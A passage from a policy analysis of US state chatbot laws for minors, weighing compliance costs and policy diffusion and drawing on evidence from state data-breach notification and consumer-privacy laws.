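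| **Separate versions plus liability** | **$6 million** | **$515,000** |
| Cheaper choice | Separate versions | Strict rule everywhere |

The app loses more per user because its customers chat for longer, but it has too few of them to justify a second version. This fits Frankenreiter's prediction that, other things equal, small firms should adopt a strict rule everywhere sooner than large ones, as should firms that do more of their business in the strict place. A small firm may also leave the state or stop serving minors if the profit from those users doesn't cover even the cheaper way of complying.

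Fairly modest changes in the assumptions would reverse both answers. If the large company expected to pay $1,000 for each misplaced child instead of $50, an amount well within SB 1119's penalties, its liability would rise from $1 million to $20 million, and applying the limit nationally would become slightly cheaper. The small app would switch the other way if a contractor offered to run its location checks and state settings for $100,000 a year, or if it grew beyond about 70,000 users under 18.

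The profit lost per user is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it could even be negative, because some parents would choose a chatbot with a time limit. A company might apply the limit in other states too to please them. It might also do so to protect its reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung recall the criticism of Nestlé for lower standards in some developing countries, and a chatbot company that limited children's use in California but not in Texas would have to explain the difference to Texans. The loss also depends on rivals, since a teenager who reaches one assistant's limit can't easily switch if every large assistant has the same limit. Siegmann and Anderljung think companies in a concentrated market can coordinate like this, and point out that Google and Facebook both applied a European code on hate speech worldwide.

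Frankenreiter tested the cost theory on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Frankenreiter compared the privacy policies of 150 American websites before and after that date, scoring each on nine of the law's requirements. By October 2018, 52 of the sites promised European visitors more than half of these requirements, but only 10 promised as much to Americans. Writing in ProMarket, Frankenreiter called Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm". Both had announced worldwide changes, which had encouraged the belief that everyone would do the same.

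This is strong evidence against the idea that online companies adopt the strictest rule because they can't afford to do otherwise. It doesn't settle the question for chatbots, because limiting a data right to Europeans costs a company less than training a second model. Frankenreiter also acknowledges that companies may find it easier to tell which country a user is in than which state.

### Which duties can stay in one state

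The cost of separate versions depends on how early in development they have to diverge. An early split, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", is expensive because the company must build, test and maintain two systems. A late split can be trivial. For example, Tesla cut back its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

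Reminders, labels, time limits, and default settings for notifications and memory are all late changes, meaning the app can check where the user is and switch each one on or off. A company can therefore confine any of them to one state, but some are more likely to spread than others. A permanent label costs almost nothing to show everywhere, and Siegmann and Anderljung see a modest chance that companies would keep such labels outside the EU because removing them might look dishonest. A time limit directly reduces use, so a company has good reason to apply it only in California.

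A state's restrictions on what a chatbot tells children may or may not affect children in other states, depending on how the company complies. To meet New York's ban on flattery, the company could add an instruction to every New York minor's session or filter the replies. Either change is easy to limit to New York. But models learn to flatter in training, and an instruction may only partly suppress this. If the company has to change the training of its main model, children in Ohio will probably get the less flattering chatbot too. A middle option is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model, which is cheap enough that a large company might keep a separate New York variant.

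The effects of requiring tests before release are hard to confine to one state, at least when users in every state share one underlying model. A model flaw found through California's required risk assessment is also present in the other 49 states. The company could fix it only for Californians, but that would be risky because a family suing in another state might use the assessment to show that the company knew about the flaw.

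Anyone can read the policies and audits a company publishes, but the promises in them may apply only to some users. Under Airbnb's American privacy policy in 2018, all users could ask for their data to be erased, but by January 2019 the company had limited this to "certain jurisdictions". Similarly, if children in California use a separate version of a chatbot, an audit of that version is poor evidence about the one that children in Texas use.

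Some duties also cost more with every user they cover. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Facebook's content moderators, who numbered between 15,000 and 35,000 according to one 2021 report. A chatbot company that had people review possible crises would face the same kind of cost, so it would have a reason to limit the reviews to states that require them.

### When no state is the strictest

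The calculation so far applies only when one state's rule is stricter than the rest. Frankenreiter calls rules nested when obeying one means obeying the other. Washington's hourly reminder and a three-hour reminder are nested, so a company that follows Washington's rule satisfies both. California's time limits and New York's banned features are not nested, because a chatbot could stop after an hour but still flatter the child, or avoid flattery but run all night. The strictest standard is then a combination of rules that no legislature has enacted. Bradford notes that a company unable to divide its market may end up following a stricter set of rules than any single regulator wanted.

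Combining the states' rules may make the chatbot less useful and less safe. For example, a 16-year-old in Ohio might want to use it to rehearse a difficult conversation with her father. Under the combined rules, the chatbot could not play a father with feelings or use what she disclosed about him last week, and it would end the session after an hour. It might also miss repeated signs of crisis, because New York's memory rule would apply in Ohio too. Each restriction has a reason, but no legislature has considered whether children are better off with all of them at once.

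Following several states' rules at once also costs more per user, which gives companies more reason to offer separate versions. Suppose the small app had to satisfy both California and New York, where 35% of its users live, and doing so raised its loss per user from $10 to $25. Applying both states' rules nationwide would lose it $650,000 a year in other states, while separate versions and liability would cost $521,000, so even a small company would choose separate versions.

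### How legislatures copy one another

Political scientists call the spread of laws between governments policy diffusion. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes it from convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike. Fifteen states could pass similar chatbot laws without copying one another if they were all reacting to the same deaths.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) uses smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 to distinguish four ways that policies spread. In learning, a government adopts a policy because it worked elsewhere. In economic competition, it considers whether it will lose business to its neighbours or gain business from them. In imitation, it copies a government it wants to resemble, without much regard to results. In coercion, a higher level of government forces or blocks its choice.

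They found signs of all four. When smoking restrictions covered another ten percentage points of a state's population, the odds that another city would adopt one rose by 49%, which they interpreted as learning. The odds of adoption were 14% lower for a city with three neighbours of its own size that had no restriction. A restriction in the nearest bigger city tripled the likelihood of adoption, but much of this effect turned out to be learning. When one model included all the mechanisms, the bigger city's restriction multiplied the odds by only about 1.6, and the effect faded within two years. State laws that barred cities from acting cut the odds by 94%.

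Shipan and Volden could not observe learning directly, so they measured the opportunity to learn. They justified this by citing good evidence that smoking restrictions worked. Legislators regulating chatbots have no such evidence. The states that acted in 2026 could draw on only a few months of experience from New York and California. They could learn which bills pass and which ones companies fight, but little about whether children were safer. Much of the copying so far must therefore be imitation, which Shipan and Volden warn can lead to inappropriate policies.

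Shared wording, such as the overlap between Connecticut's and Washington's lists of manipulative techniques, is better evidence of copying than timing is. The original text may come from outside a legislature. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) searched states' advice to schools for identical phrases and found passages in West Virginia's and Utah's documents that match a template from TeachAI. A company or advocacy group can shape the law in several states by supplying the first usable draft, which helps explain why Google has been drafting chatbot bills.

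As more states copy a strict law, fewer of a company's users live outside those states, so the company has less to lose by applying the limit everywhere. In the example of the large assistant, the company would be better off financially applying the limit in every state once strict states hold more than 75% of its young users. California, New York and Texas together account for only about 41% of Claude's US use, so many more legislatures would have to act.

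### Would states compete by weakening their rules?

The opposing theory is the race to the bottom. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) summarises the argument that governments compete for investment by lowering the cost of doing business. If one state relaxes its rules to attract companies, its neighbours must follow or lose jobs, and they all end up with weaker rules than they wanted. Shipan and Volden cite welfare as the classic American example because states may cut benefits for fear of attracting poor people from elsewhere.

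The argument is weaker for chatbots because which state's law applies depends on the user's location, so a company could not escape SB 1119 by moving from San Francisco to Austin. Bradford adds that, contrary to predictions, businesses have not moved on a large scale to places with lax pollution rules. Vogel observes in *How Environmental Policies Can Promote Economic Growth* that California has been the richest state for half a century while leading the country in environmental regulation. This shows that strict rules and growth can coexist, though California might have grown faster without them.

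Companies can still pressure a legislature without moving. They can threaten to withhold a product from the state's residents or to build their next office elsewhere, and a governor may take the threat seriously even if the law would still apply. Small states are more exposed to the threat of losing a product, because a company gives up little by leaving them, while California is more exposed to the threat about offices, since so many AI companies have theirs there.

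## Did state data-breach laws make personal data safer?

Like the chatbot laws, data-breach notification laws differ from state to state. They require a company to tell people when it loses control of their personal information, and all fifty states passed them between 2003 and 2018. Congress never replaced them with a general federal law, so researchers have had two decades to measure their effects.

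The laws' main purpose was to reduce identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone else's details, such as a Social Security number, to open accounts or run up charges. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) puts the cost of identity theft to American companies and consumers at $56 billion in 2005. Breaches at companies caused up to 35% of known cases.

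### California's law and the ChoicePoint letters

In April 2002 intruders broke into a state data centre in Sacramento that held public employees' personal information. Its managers waited two months before telling the people affected, who included state legislators. The legislature was already considering a breach notification bill, and *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) reports that it then passed by 78 votes to none. The governor signed it as SB 1386 on September 25, 2002, and it took effect on July 1, 2003. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators behind it, later credited its passage to accidents that included "a spelling error, an afterthought" and a page-three news story.

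SB 1386 covers any company that does business in California and holds residents' unencrypted personal information, meaning a name together with something like a Social Security or bank account number. If an outsider has probably obtained that information, the company must notify those residents. The duty depends on where the customer lives, so a shop in Oregon must notify its Californian customers. Legislators hoped that people who were warned would protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit so nobody could open an account in their name. They also hoped that companies would improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of telling customers about a breach.

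In February 2005, California's law also led to warnings for people in other states. Fraudsters had tricked ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information to other businesses, into giving them consumers' records. ChoicePoint first notified Californians, as the law required. Within days it promised to notify 110,000 people elsewhere, according to a press report listed in Joerling's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2010). Other newspapers counted 4,500 victims around Washington, D.C., and 5,000 in Illinois. The total reached 163,000. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and fewer than 10% of the victims accepted its free credit monitoring, according to a preprint of the study by Romanosky and colleagues.

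No other state had a breach notification law in force at the time, so ChoicePoint sent the other letters voluntarily. It probably did so because letters cost little, the Californian ones had already made the fraud public, and it would otherwise have had to explain to victims in Illinois why it had told them nothing. But that decision did not oblige ChoicePoint or any other company to do the same after later breaches.

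### Fifty versions of one law

Other legislatures soon made the duty permanent. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, count ten states that enacted a law in 2005, 16 in 2006 and 18 over the following three years. The last five had followed by 2018, when South Dakota and then Alabama passed their laws. Murciano-Goroff notes that all these states used California's law as a basic template. States with more identity theft did not act sooner, which suggests that legislators were mostly copying one another rather than responding to local need.

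State laws differ in what triggers the duty to notify. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) compares them in a state-by-state table. Florida requires notice when an intruder gains access to the data, California when someone acquires it, and Hawaii only if someone has misused it or might do so. Most states excuse a company from notifying if it investigates and concludes that the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone, but California doesn't. The laws also differ in how they define personal information and how they treat the theft of encrypted data along with its key.

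Penalties and public disclosure also vary by state. In 2009, the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida, while many states set no maximum. By 2019, 22 states required companies to notify the attorney general of breaches, but only ten published the details.

Many states still require notice only "without unreasonable delay", while others set deadlines, usually of 45, 60 or 90 days. California had no deadline for 22 years. SB 446, which Governor Newsom signed on October 3, 2025, gives companies 30 calendar days to notify people, with extra time to help a police investigation or establish the extent of the breach, according to Orrick's *California strengthens its data breach notification requirements* (2025). Pillsbury reports that State Senator Melissa Hurtado, the bill's author, argued that without a deadline people might not hear of a breach for a year or more.

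### Why Congress never passed a uniform law

Congress held at least four hearings on breach notification in 2005 alone. It has since imposed duties on particular sectors, including health care and critical infrastructure. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) reports that general bills failed in 2011 and 2014. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a broad privacy bill introduced in 2022, would have left the states' breach laws in place.

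Congress has not passed a federal law, although Vaaler and Greenwood point out that both companies and consumer groups have favoured one. Kesari blames gridlock in Congress and describes a long argument over whether a federal law should override state laws. Companies wanted one rule in place of many, while defenders of the state laws feared that a uniform rule would stop states from improving on it. After the credit bureau Equifax lost the records of 147 million people in 2017, consumer groups worried that federal proposals on credit freezes would override stronger state protections.

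The states passed their laws quickly, which probably made it harder to agree on a federal one. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a law, so a federal bill that only required notification would have given most consumers nothing new and could have overridden the stronger parts of their state's law. Consumer groups therefore had reason to support only a strict bill or a federal minimum that states could exceed, and neither would have given companies much of the simplicity they wanted.

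### How researchers compare the states

Nobody can observe what a state's identity-theft rate would have been without its breach law, so economists usually estimate it from the trend in states that had no law. Kesari illustrates this method, called difference-in-differences, with Colorado and New Mexico. Colorado had 92.5 identity-theft reports per 100,000 people in 2006, the year of its law, and 89 a year later. In New Mexico, which had no law, the rate rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado had followed New Mexico's trend without the law, its rate would also have risen by 4.5. It fell by 3.5 instead, so the estimated effect of the law is eight fewer reports per 100,000 people.

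The weak point is the assumption that the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel. Staggered adoption, in which states pass similar laws in different years, makes the comparison more convincing. A recession or a huge national breach affects states with and without a law in the same year, so its effect largely cancels out. A local event, such as a police crackdown in Denver, matters less when there is data from dozens of states before and after their laws passed.

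The timing of the laws also has to be unrelated to the trend in identity theft. If states had acted just as identity theft was peaking, it would have fallen afterwards anyway, and researchers would have wrongly credited the laws. Simitian's spelling error helps researchers because it had nothing to do with that trend.

A harder problem is that a law may change conduct in states that don't have it. If a national company improves its security everywhere because of California's law, security also improves in the comparison states, and the measured effect shrinks. Bisogni and Asghari count eight states with laws in 2005, with about a third of US firms, and 40 in 2008, with 84%. A law passed late may have changed little because companies in that state had already adapted.

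### Why more reported breaches may be good news

Reporting laws also distort the figures people use to judge them. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year, of which 20 become public. A new law leads them to improve their security, and breaches fall to 80, but 60 of these become public. The published count has tripled even though breaches have fallen by a fifth.

Bisogni and Asghari found signs of this in 13 years of data. Reported breaches rose by about 11% (plus or minus 12 points) after a state passed a law. They rose by a further 28% (plus or minus 12 points) where the attorney general also published companies' notices. Publication had no clear effect on identity theft, so the extra reports were probably of breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

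Identity theft is a better measure, but it has a similar flaw. The figures come from victims' complaints, mostly collected by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. A breach letter may lead someone to check her credit report, discover fraud and file a complaint. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by using how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft as a rough measure of public awareness, and their result held.

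Much identity theft also doesn't involve companies' computers. In one survey cited by Bisogni and Asghari, 43% of victims who knew how the thief had got their details blamed a lost or stolen wallet, and only 11% blamed a data breach. Even a perfect breach law could have only a modest effect on total identity theft.

### Did identity theft fall?

Romanosky and colleagues compared states using FTC complaints from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that data-breach laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. Their preprint gives 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, after adjusting for income, unemployment, population and other fraud. Stricter laws, such as those that let victims sue, did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones.

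This estimate is uncertain. *State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2009) reports that a first version of the study, with data to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%. That effect was not statistically significant. The later version also describes its result as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but its data cover identity theft of every kind. If breaches cause 35% of all cases, a 6.1% fall in the total means breach-related theft fell by about 17%. If they cause 11%, it fell by more than half, which is hard to believe when so few people act on the letters.

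Later studies covering longer periods found smaller effects. Bisogni and Asghari used figures for every state from 2005 to 2017 and a statistical model that lets states differ but assumes they have much in common. They estimated a fall of 2.5%, plus or minus three points, so the true effect could be zero. Their data start two years after California's law took effect, so they miss its initial effect.

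Vaaler and Greenwood studied 2005 to 2019 and found that identity theft fell only up to 2010. Over the whole period, they found no effect on identity theft and no fall in the number or size of breaches. The breach result is weaker evidence than it looks because they could count only breaches that became public, so better reporting could have masked a real decline.

An early effect could fade for two reasons. Companies may have improved their practices nationwide to satisfy the first laws, leaving later ones little to add. If so, the laws worked better than the estimates show. Or people may have stopped paying attention as they received more breach letters, so the laws stopped working. Complaint figures can't show which of these happened.

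Kesari instead asked which parts of the laws matter, using identity-theft complaints from 2000 to 2020 and a method called synthetic control. The method compares each state that has a given provision with a mix of states that don't, weighted to match the first state's identity-theft rates before the provision took effect. The difference in rates afterwards is the estimated effect.

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
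|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| Company must also notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Company must also notify credit-reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed deadline for notice | −9.32% |
| Duty covers encrypted data stolen with its key | −11.46% |
| Victims may sue | −3.40% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.91% |

The last row is surprising because a law without an exemption looks stricter. Kesari suggests that the exemption gives companies a reason to invest in security beforehand, since they can avoid sending letters if they show that a breach was harmless. Without it, a careful company has to send the same letters as a careless one.

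These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The main results are listed without margins of error, and the artificial twins matched worst for deadlines. If a state added a deadline and notice to the attorney general in the same bill, their effects would be hard to separate. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, found the opposite for deadlines, encryption and the low-risk exemption. Both studies found that notifying regulators and credit agencies helps, so that conclusion is more reliable.

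*Do data breach notification laws reduce medical identity theft?* (Kesari, 2022) examined medical identity theft, the use of another person's details to obtain treatment or goods. After California tightened its notification standards in 2016, complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fell by an estimated 3.5 per 100,000 people compared with a synthetic California, a weighted combination of other states. This supports the idea that later improvements to a law can matter, but it is a single case, and other changes in California around the same time could have contributed.

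The evidence is consistent with a small fall in identity theft, mostly in the early years, but also with no effect. A 2024 paper, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, still describes the question as "far from settled".

### Did companies improve their security?

Instead of complaint figures, Murciano-Goroff studied the companies' web servers, the software that delivers a website to visitors and usually sends its version number as well. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, had saved these version numbers, so Murciano-Goroff could work out how old each company's software was in any month. Age matters because updates fix security flaws, and the companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicised hack.

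The study compared companies based in California with companies elsewhere, before and after SB 1386. A national retailer in Ohio would have Californian customers and fall under the law too, so the study used only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and left out the states bordering California.

After the law, Californian companies that used Apache, the most popular server software, ran versions about ten days newer than they otherwise would have. The software's average age was 19 months, and the improvement was between 1.7% and 2.8%, depending on how the study treated companies that hid their version number. For companies with more than 250 employees, it was around 7%. The study found no measurable change among users of Microsoft's server, but that software revealed only its major versions, so the study could not detect smaller updates.

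This is fairly direct evidence that the law changed behaviour, but not by much. Server updates are only one part of security, though, and companies may have responded more in other ways. Murciano-Goroff cites a study by Miller and Tucker which found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with notification laws. Many of those laws excuse companies from notifying anyone if the lost data was encrypted, which gave hospitals a clear incentive to take that specific precaution.

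### How far the precedent applies to chatbots

Chatbot laws are spreading from state to state much as breach laws did, and both protect a state's residents wherever the company is based. The breach laws also show that a patchwork of state laws can last for decades even when most of the people involved say they want a federal law.

The breach-letter results are discouraging for chatbot rules that depend on users acting on information. In a survey cited by Romanosky and colleagues, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach letters. A 15-year-old can just as easily ignore an hourly reminder that her companion is a machine. Kesari's results are somewhat more encouraging for the reports that Colorado and California will require chatbot operators to send to state agencies, because an agency has the staff and powers to act on them.

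Those reports will need careful reading, because Washington will make operators publish how many users they referred to crisis services, and an operator that gets better at detecting suicidal messages will publish a higher number. Researchers will also find it harder to compare states before and after their laws take effect, since nine states' chatbot laws start within a single year and the data-breach laws were more spread out.

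ChoicePoint is a poor guide to what chatbot companies will do with the more expensive rules, though its choice is a better precedent for cheap measures such as permanent labels and crisis referrals. A company with breach victims in fifty states can meet the earliest deadline and send everyone the same letter, containing everything that any state requires. It pays only when it has a breach, and the letter leaves its product unchanged. California's daily limit for minors, by contrast, would keep costing a company money wherever the company applied it.

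Compliance is also harder to establish for chatbot laws than for breach laws. A regulator can check whether a company sent a letter within 30 days, but a ban on flattering children applies to millions of replies that nobody wrote in advance. Although a company can send everyone the same letter, it can't be sure that its chatbot will treat two children alike, even in the same state.

This difference also limits how much we can infer from the modest results of breach laws about the likely benefits of chatbot laws. The basic breach law required a company to disclose a breach but let it decide whether to fix the cause. Many chatbot rules regulate the harmful conduct directly. If an operator obeys New York's ban on encouraging secrecy, a child no longer gets messages urging her to hide the conversation from her parents, whether or not she or her parents respond to a warning.

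## Did state privacy laws converge, fragment or lead to a federal law?

State consumer-privacy laws resemble the chatbot laws more closely than breach laws do, because they restrict something that companies do every day and earn money from. A website loses advertising income when a user tells it to stop selling her data, much as a chatbot company loses usage when it has to end a session. Since 2018, 24 states have passed a comprehensive privacy law, which covers personal data in general, not only particular kinds such as health or financial records. Companies have had almost seven years to decide how to treat people in different states, and researchers have measured what many of them did.

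### California's law and Virginia's

In 2018, campaigners were about to put a privacy law to California's voters, but they dropped it when legislators agreed to pass a slightly milder version, according to *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024). That version, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), took effect on January 1, 2020. It lets Californians find out what information a business has about them, have it deleted, and forbid the business to sell it. "Selling" includes giving data to another company for anything of value, which covers much of online advertising. Businesses that sell data had to put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on their homepage.

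California's law applied to for-profit businesses that had annual revenue of at least $25 million, sold the data of at least 50,000 Californians a year, or made half their revenue from such sales. In November 2020 voters approved a revision, the California Privacy Rights Act, which took effect in 2023. It extended the right to opt out to data that companies share for advertising without being paid, added limits on the use of sensitive information, and created a state privacy agency. It also raised the 50,000 threshold to 100,000. Van Nortwick and Wilson (2022), in *Setting the Bar Low*, estimated that 9,998 websites had enough Californian visitors to meet the old threshold but only 5,417 had enough to meet the new one, so the stricter law may reach fewer companies.

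In 2021, Virginia passed a weaker law than California's. It gives people similar rights to see, correct and delete their data, and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. But it treats a transfer of data as a sale only if money changes hands, and it lets companies choose how to offer the opt-out. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem. In California, people can also sue, but only over certain data breaches.

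Most later states followed Virginia's model. JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* counts eight new laws in 2023, seven in 2024 and none in 2025. Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* reports that Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed theirs between March and June 2026. It also notes that some lists omit Florida because its law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* says the four newest laws largely keep to the familiar framework.

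The laws still differ in ways that are easy to miss. In one state, for example, the right to see your data may cover only what you gave the company yourself. But for many duties, a company that meets a stricter state's requirements also meets those of more lenient states. *Making Sense of the Patchwork of US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Friel and Kiosse, 2024) advises companies that a privacy policy written for California or Colorado will generally suffice in other states, with a few exceptions such as Rhode Island.

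### Who wrote the model bill

Industry helped bring about this agreement among the states. Reuters reported in November 2021 that Amazon had drafted the bill that became Virginia's law, after increasing its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. Amazon replied that the report drew wrong conclusions from early and incomplete drafts of company documents.

Business groups defend the model on its record. Crenshaw (2026), a senior vice president at the US Chamber of Commerce, calls it the "Consensus Privacy Approach" and describes California and Maryland as outliers whose stricter rules impose significant costs. The number of states that have passed the model is weak evidence that it protects people, because a bill that comes with finished text and without organised business opposition is much easier to pass. Still, legislators of both parties have voted for it, and a company's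 involvement in drafting a law doesn't make the law bad.

Agreement among the states has also become an argument against improving the model. In May 2026, Lenz showed Vermont's legislators where the state's bill departed from other laws (*CT25 Comparative Analysis*, 2026). Lenz objected that the bill's definition of de-identified data was "an outlier among other state comprehensive laws" and that it would force health-care standards on other businesses. The second objection is about the definition's effects, but the first would apply to any state that tried something new.

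### Maryland, Washington and Illinois

Maryland's 2024 law, in force since October 2025, departs furthest from the model. It lets a company collect only the data reasonably necessary to provide the product the user asked for, while most states let a company collect data for any purpose it discloses and leave it to the user to object. In Maryland, a flashlight app could not collect its users' locations, even if it disclosed this in its privacy policy. The law also bans the sale of sensitive data, such as health information and precise location, even if the user agrees.

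Washington has no comprehensive privacy law, but its My Health My Data Act of 2023 is one of the strictest privacy laws on a single subject. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can sue over violations under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which also lets them sue over chatbots.

Illinois has no comprehensive law either. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Google responded by limiting a product by state. In 2018 it offered a popular feature that matched selfies with paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas, which also regulates biometric data. Facebook paid $650 million to settle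 an Illinois class action over face recognition in photographs, and in November 2021 it announced that it would close the system for everyone and delete more than a billion people's face data. Few other state privacy laws have cost a company so much, but Facebook also had other reasons to close the system, including public criticism and the prospect of new rules.

### What companies extended to other states

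In November 2019, Microsoft announced that it would extend the CCPA's core rights to all its US customers. The announcement said many customers already had stronger controls, because Microsoft had extended Europe's data rights to customers worldwide in 2018. Honouring California's rights in other states therefore required little new work, so the announcement is weaker evidence that California sets national privacy rules than it is often taken to be. Microsoft also called on other states and Congress to pass stronger laws, which would bind its competitors too.

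Tran and colleagues checked 1,016 websites for opt-out links twice a month from January to July 2023, using internet connections in five states. They found a link in at least one state on 581 sites. Of these, 453 (78%) showed it in all five states, including Illinois, where no law required it. Another 55 showed it only in California and Virginia, 25 only in those two states and Colorado, and nine only in California. The number of sites showing the link in Colorado rose sharply around July, when that state's law took effect, so some companies were adding states one at a time.

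A link doesn't prove that a user can exercise the right it offers. Anyone in Illinois could click on Walmart's link, but if they then selected Illinois as their state, Walmart told them it would not take their request. It added that it was advocating "a national law that creates a consistent approach for all states". The telecoms company Lumen let Californians opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, but offered Virginians a choice only about sales and targeted advertising. Tran and colleagues did not test how many of the 453 sites would have honoured a request from outside California, so the 78% is an upper limit on the share that extended the right itself beyond the state.

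In late 2020, Van Nortwick and Wilson found 12,222 sites with the link, of which 2,101 (17%) hid it altogether from visitors who appeared to be outside California. Almost all of the sites that hid it were among the 100,000 most popular. Van Nortwick and Wilson suggest that only popular sites may have the resources to do this, which fits the earlier prediction that large firms will split their products sooner than small ones.

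Privacy policies can also hide information from people in other states. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, examined the policies of 123 large companies. In 77 of them, specific statements about practices such as selling data seemed to appear only in sections addressed to residents of places like California or the EU, while the general section was vaguer. By a stricter count, the number was 54. A Texan would probably skip a section headed "Your California Privacy Rights", though Brackin did not test whether people do. The companies were also chosen deliberately, so these shares may not hold for other companies.

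### A signal from the browser

Opting out site by site takes more time than most people will spend. Global Privacy Control automates the opt-out. When a user turns it on, her browser adds a short code to every request it sends to a website, which means that the site should not sell or share her data. *Technical Report* (2025), a survey of web privacy proposals, credits the idea to Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck, who worked with newspapers, browser makers and consumer groups.

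Every major browser had adopted an earlier signal, Do Not Track, but websites could ignore it because no law required them to respond. California changed this in 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in a case over its failure to honour Global Privacy Control. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, Colorado has since imposed a similar requirement, and Connecticut, Montana, Oregon and Texas also recognise such signals. In 2025 the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut began jointly investigating companies that may be ignoring these signals.

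*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that from 2027 California will require every browser to include the signal. Browser makers are unlikely to maintain a separate product for Californians, so users in Ohio will probably get the setting too. But a website that receives the signal can estimate a visitor's location and ignore the signal if she appears to be in Ohio. The law may therefore change browsers nationally while leaving most websites free to treat people differently by state.

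### How many websites obey

Several teams have measured compliance in California. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (O'Connor, Siebel and colleagues, 2020) inspected the 500 most popular US websites by hand. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) used automated browsers to send the Global Privacy Control signal to thousands of sites. Both then checked the consent string, a code in which a site records the visitor's choice so that advertisers can see it.

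| Study | When | Sites in the calculation | What counted as compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nortwick and Wilson | Mid-2020 | 9,998 with enough Californian visitors | Opt-out link on homepage | 18% |
| O'Connor and colleagues | Early 2021 | 228 that acknowledged selling data | Link with the exact wording | 80% |
| Tran and colleagues | July 2023 | 496 of US companies with revenue of $25 million or more | Opt-out link | 70% |
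| Hausladen and colleagues | April 2024 | 3,566 that sold or shared data and recorded opt-outs | Opt-out recorded after the signal | 45% |
| Aziz and Wilson | August 2025 | 1,092 using the newest type of consent string | Opt-out recorded after the signal | 47% |

The first two rates differ so much mainly because the studies counted different sites. O'Connor and colleagues counted only very popular sites that admitted to selling data, and companies that admit this have usually read the law. Van Nortwick and Wilson included any site that seemed popular enough to be covered, though some may not have sold data. They also had to estimate how many Californians visited each site, and they first visited the sites from Boston, so they missed some links that appeared only in California. The true rate in 2020 was probably well above 18% and well below 80%.

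Tran and colleagues' figure is more useful because they checked whether companies without an opt-out link claimed not to sell personal information. Fewer than 30% did. About 45% of the existing links broke the rules on wording or appearance. Hausladen and colleagues, who include Zimmeck, could check only about a third of the sites that seemed to sell data, because the others kept no readable record of opt-outs. Among the sites they could check, compliance hardly changed over five months.

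Hausladen and colleagues found that only 15% of sites with the newest type of string recorded the opt-out correctly in April 2024, so Aziz and Wilson's 47% is a large rise in 16 months. But the opt-out often doesn't reach advertisers. Aziz and Wilson found that 83% of the advertisers in their data never received a consent string. Depending on the opt-out method, between 5% and 7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels, the invisible images that advertisers use to follow people, while 29% to 38% loaded as many as before or more. Some of this may be legal, because a site is allowed to keep passing data to a company that has agreed by contract not to use it for its own purposes, but outsiders can't see those contracts.

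In April 2026 the firm webXray audited more than 7,000 popular sites and reached harsher conclusions. It reported that Google kept tracking users in 86% of cases despite the opt-out signal, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%, according to CalMatters. Google said the audit rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work". Microsoft said it opts users out of sharing data for personalised advertising but needs some cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser, for other purposes. Both replies have some merit, since the CCPA restricts selling and sharing data, not setting cookies. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* also points out that webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for violations. The audit's percentages probably overstate lawbreaking, but Aziz and Wilson, who are university researchers, also found that much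 tracking continues after people opt out. Microsoft's 2019 promise to all Americans means less if Californians, who have a legal right to opt out, can't be sure that opting out works.

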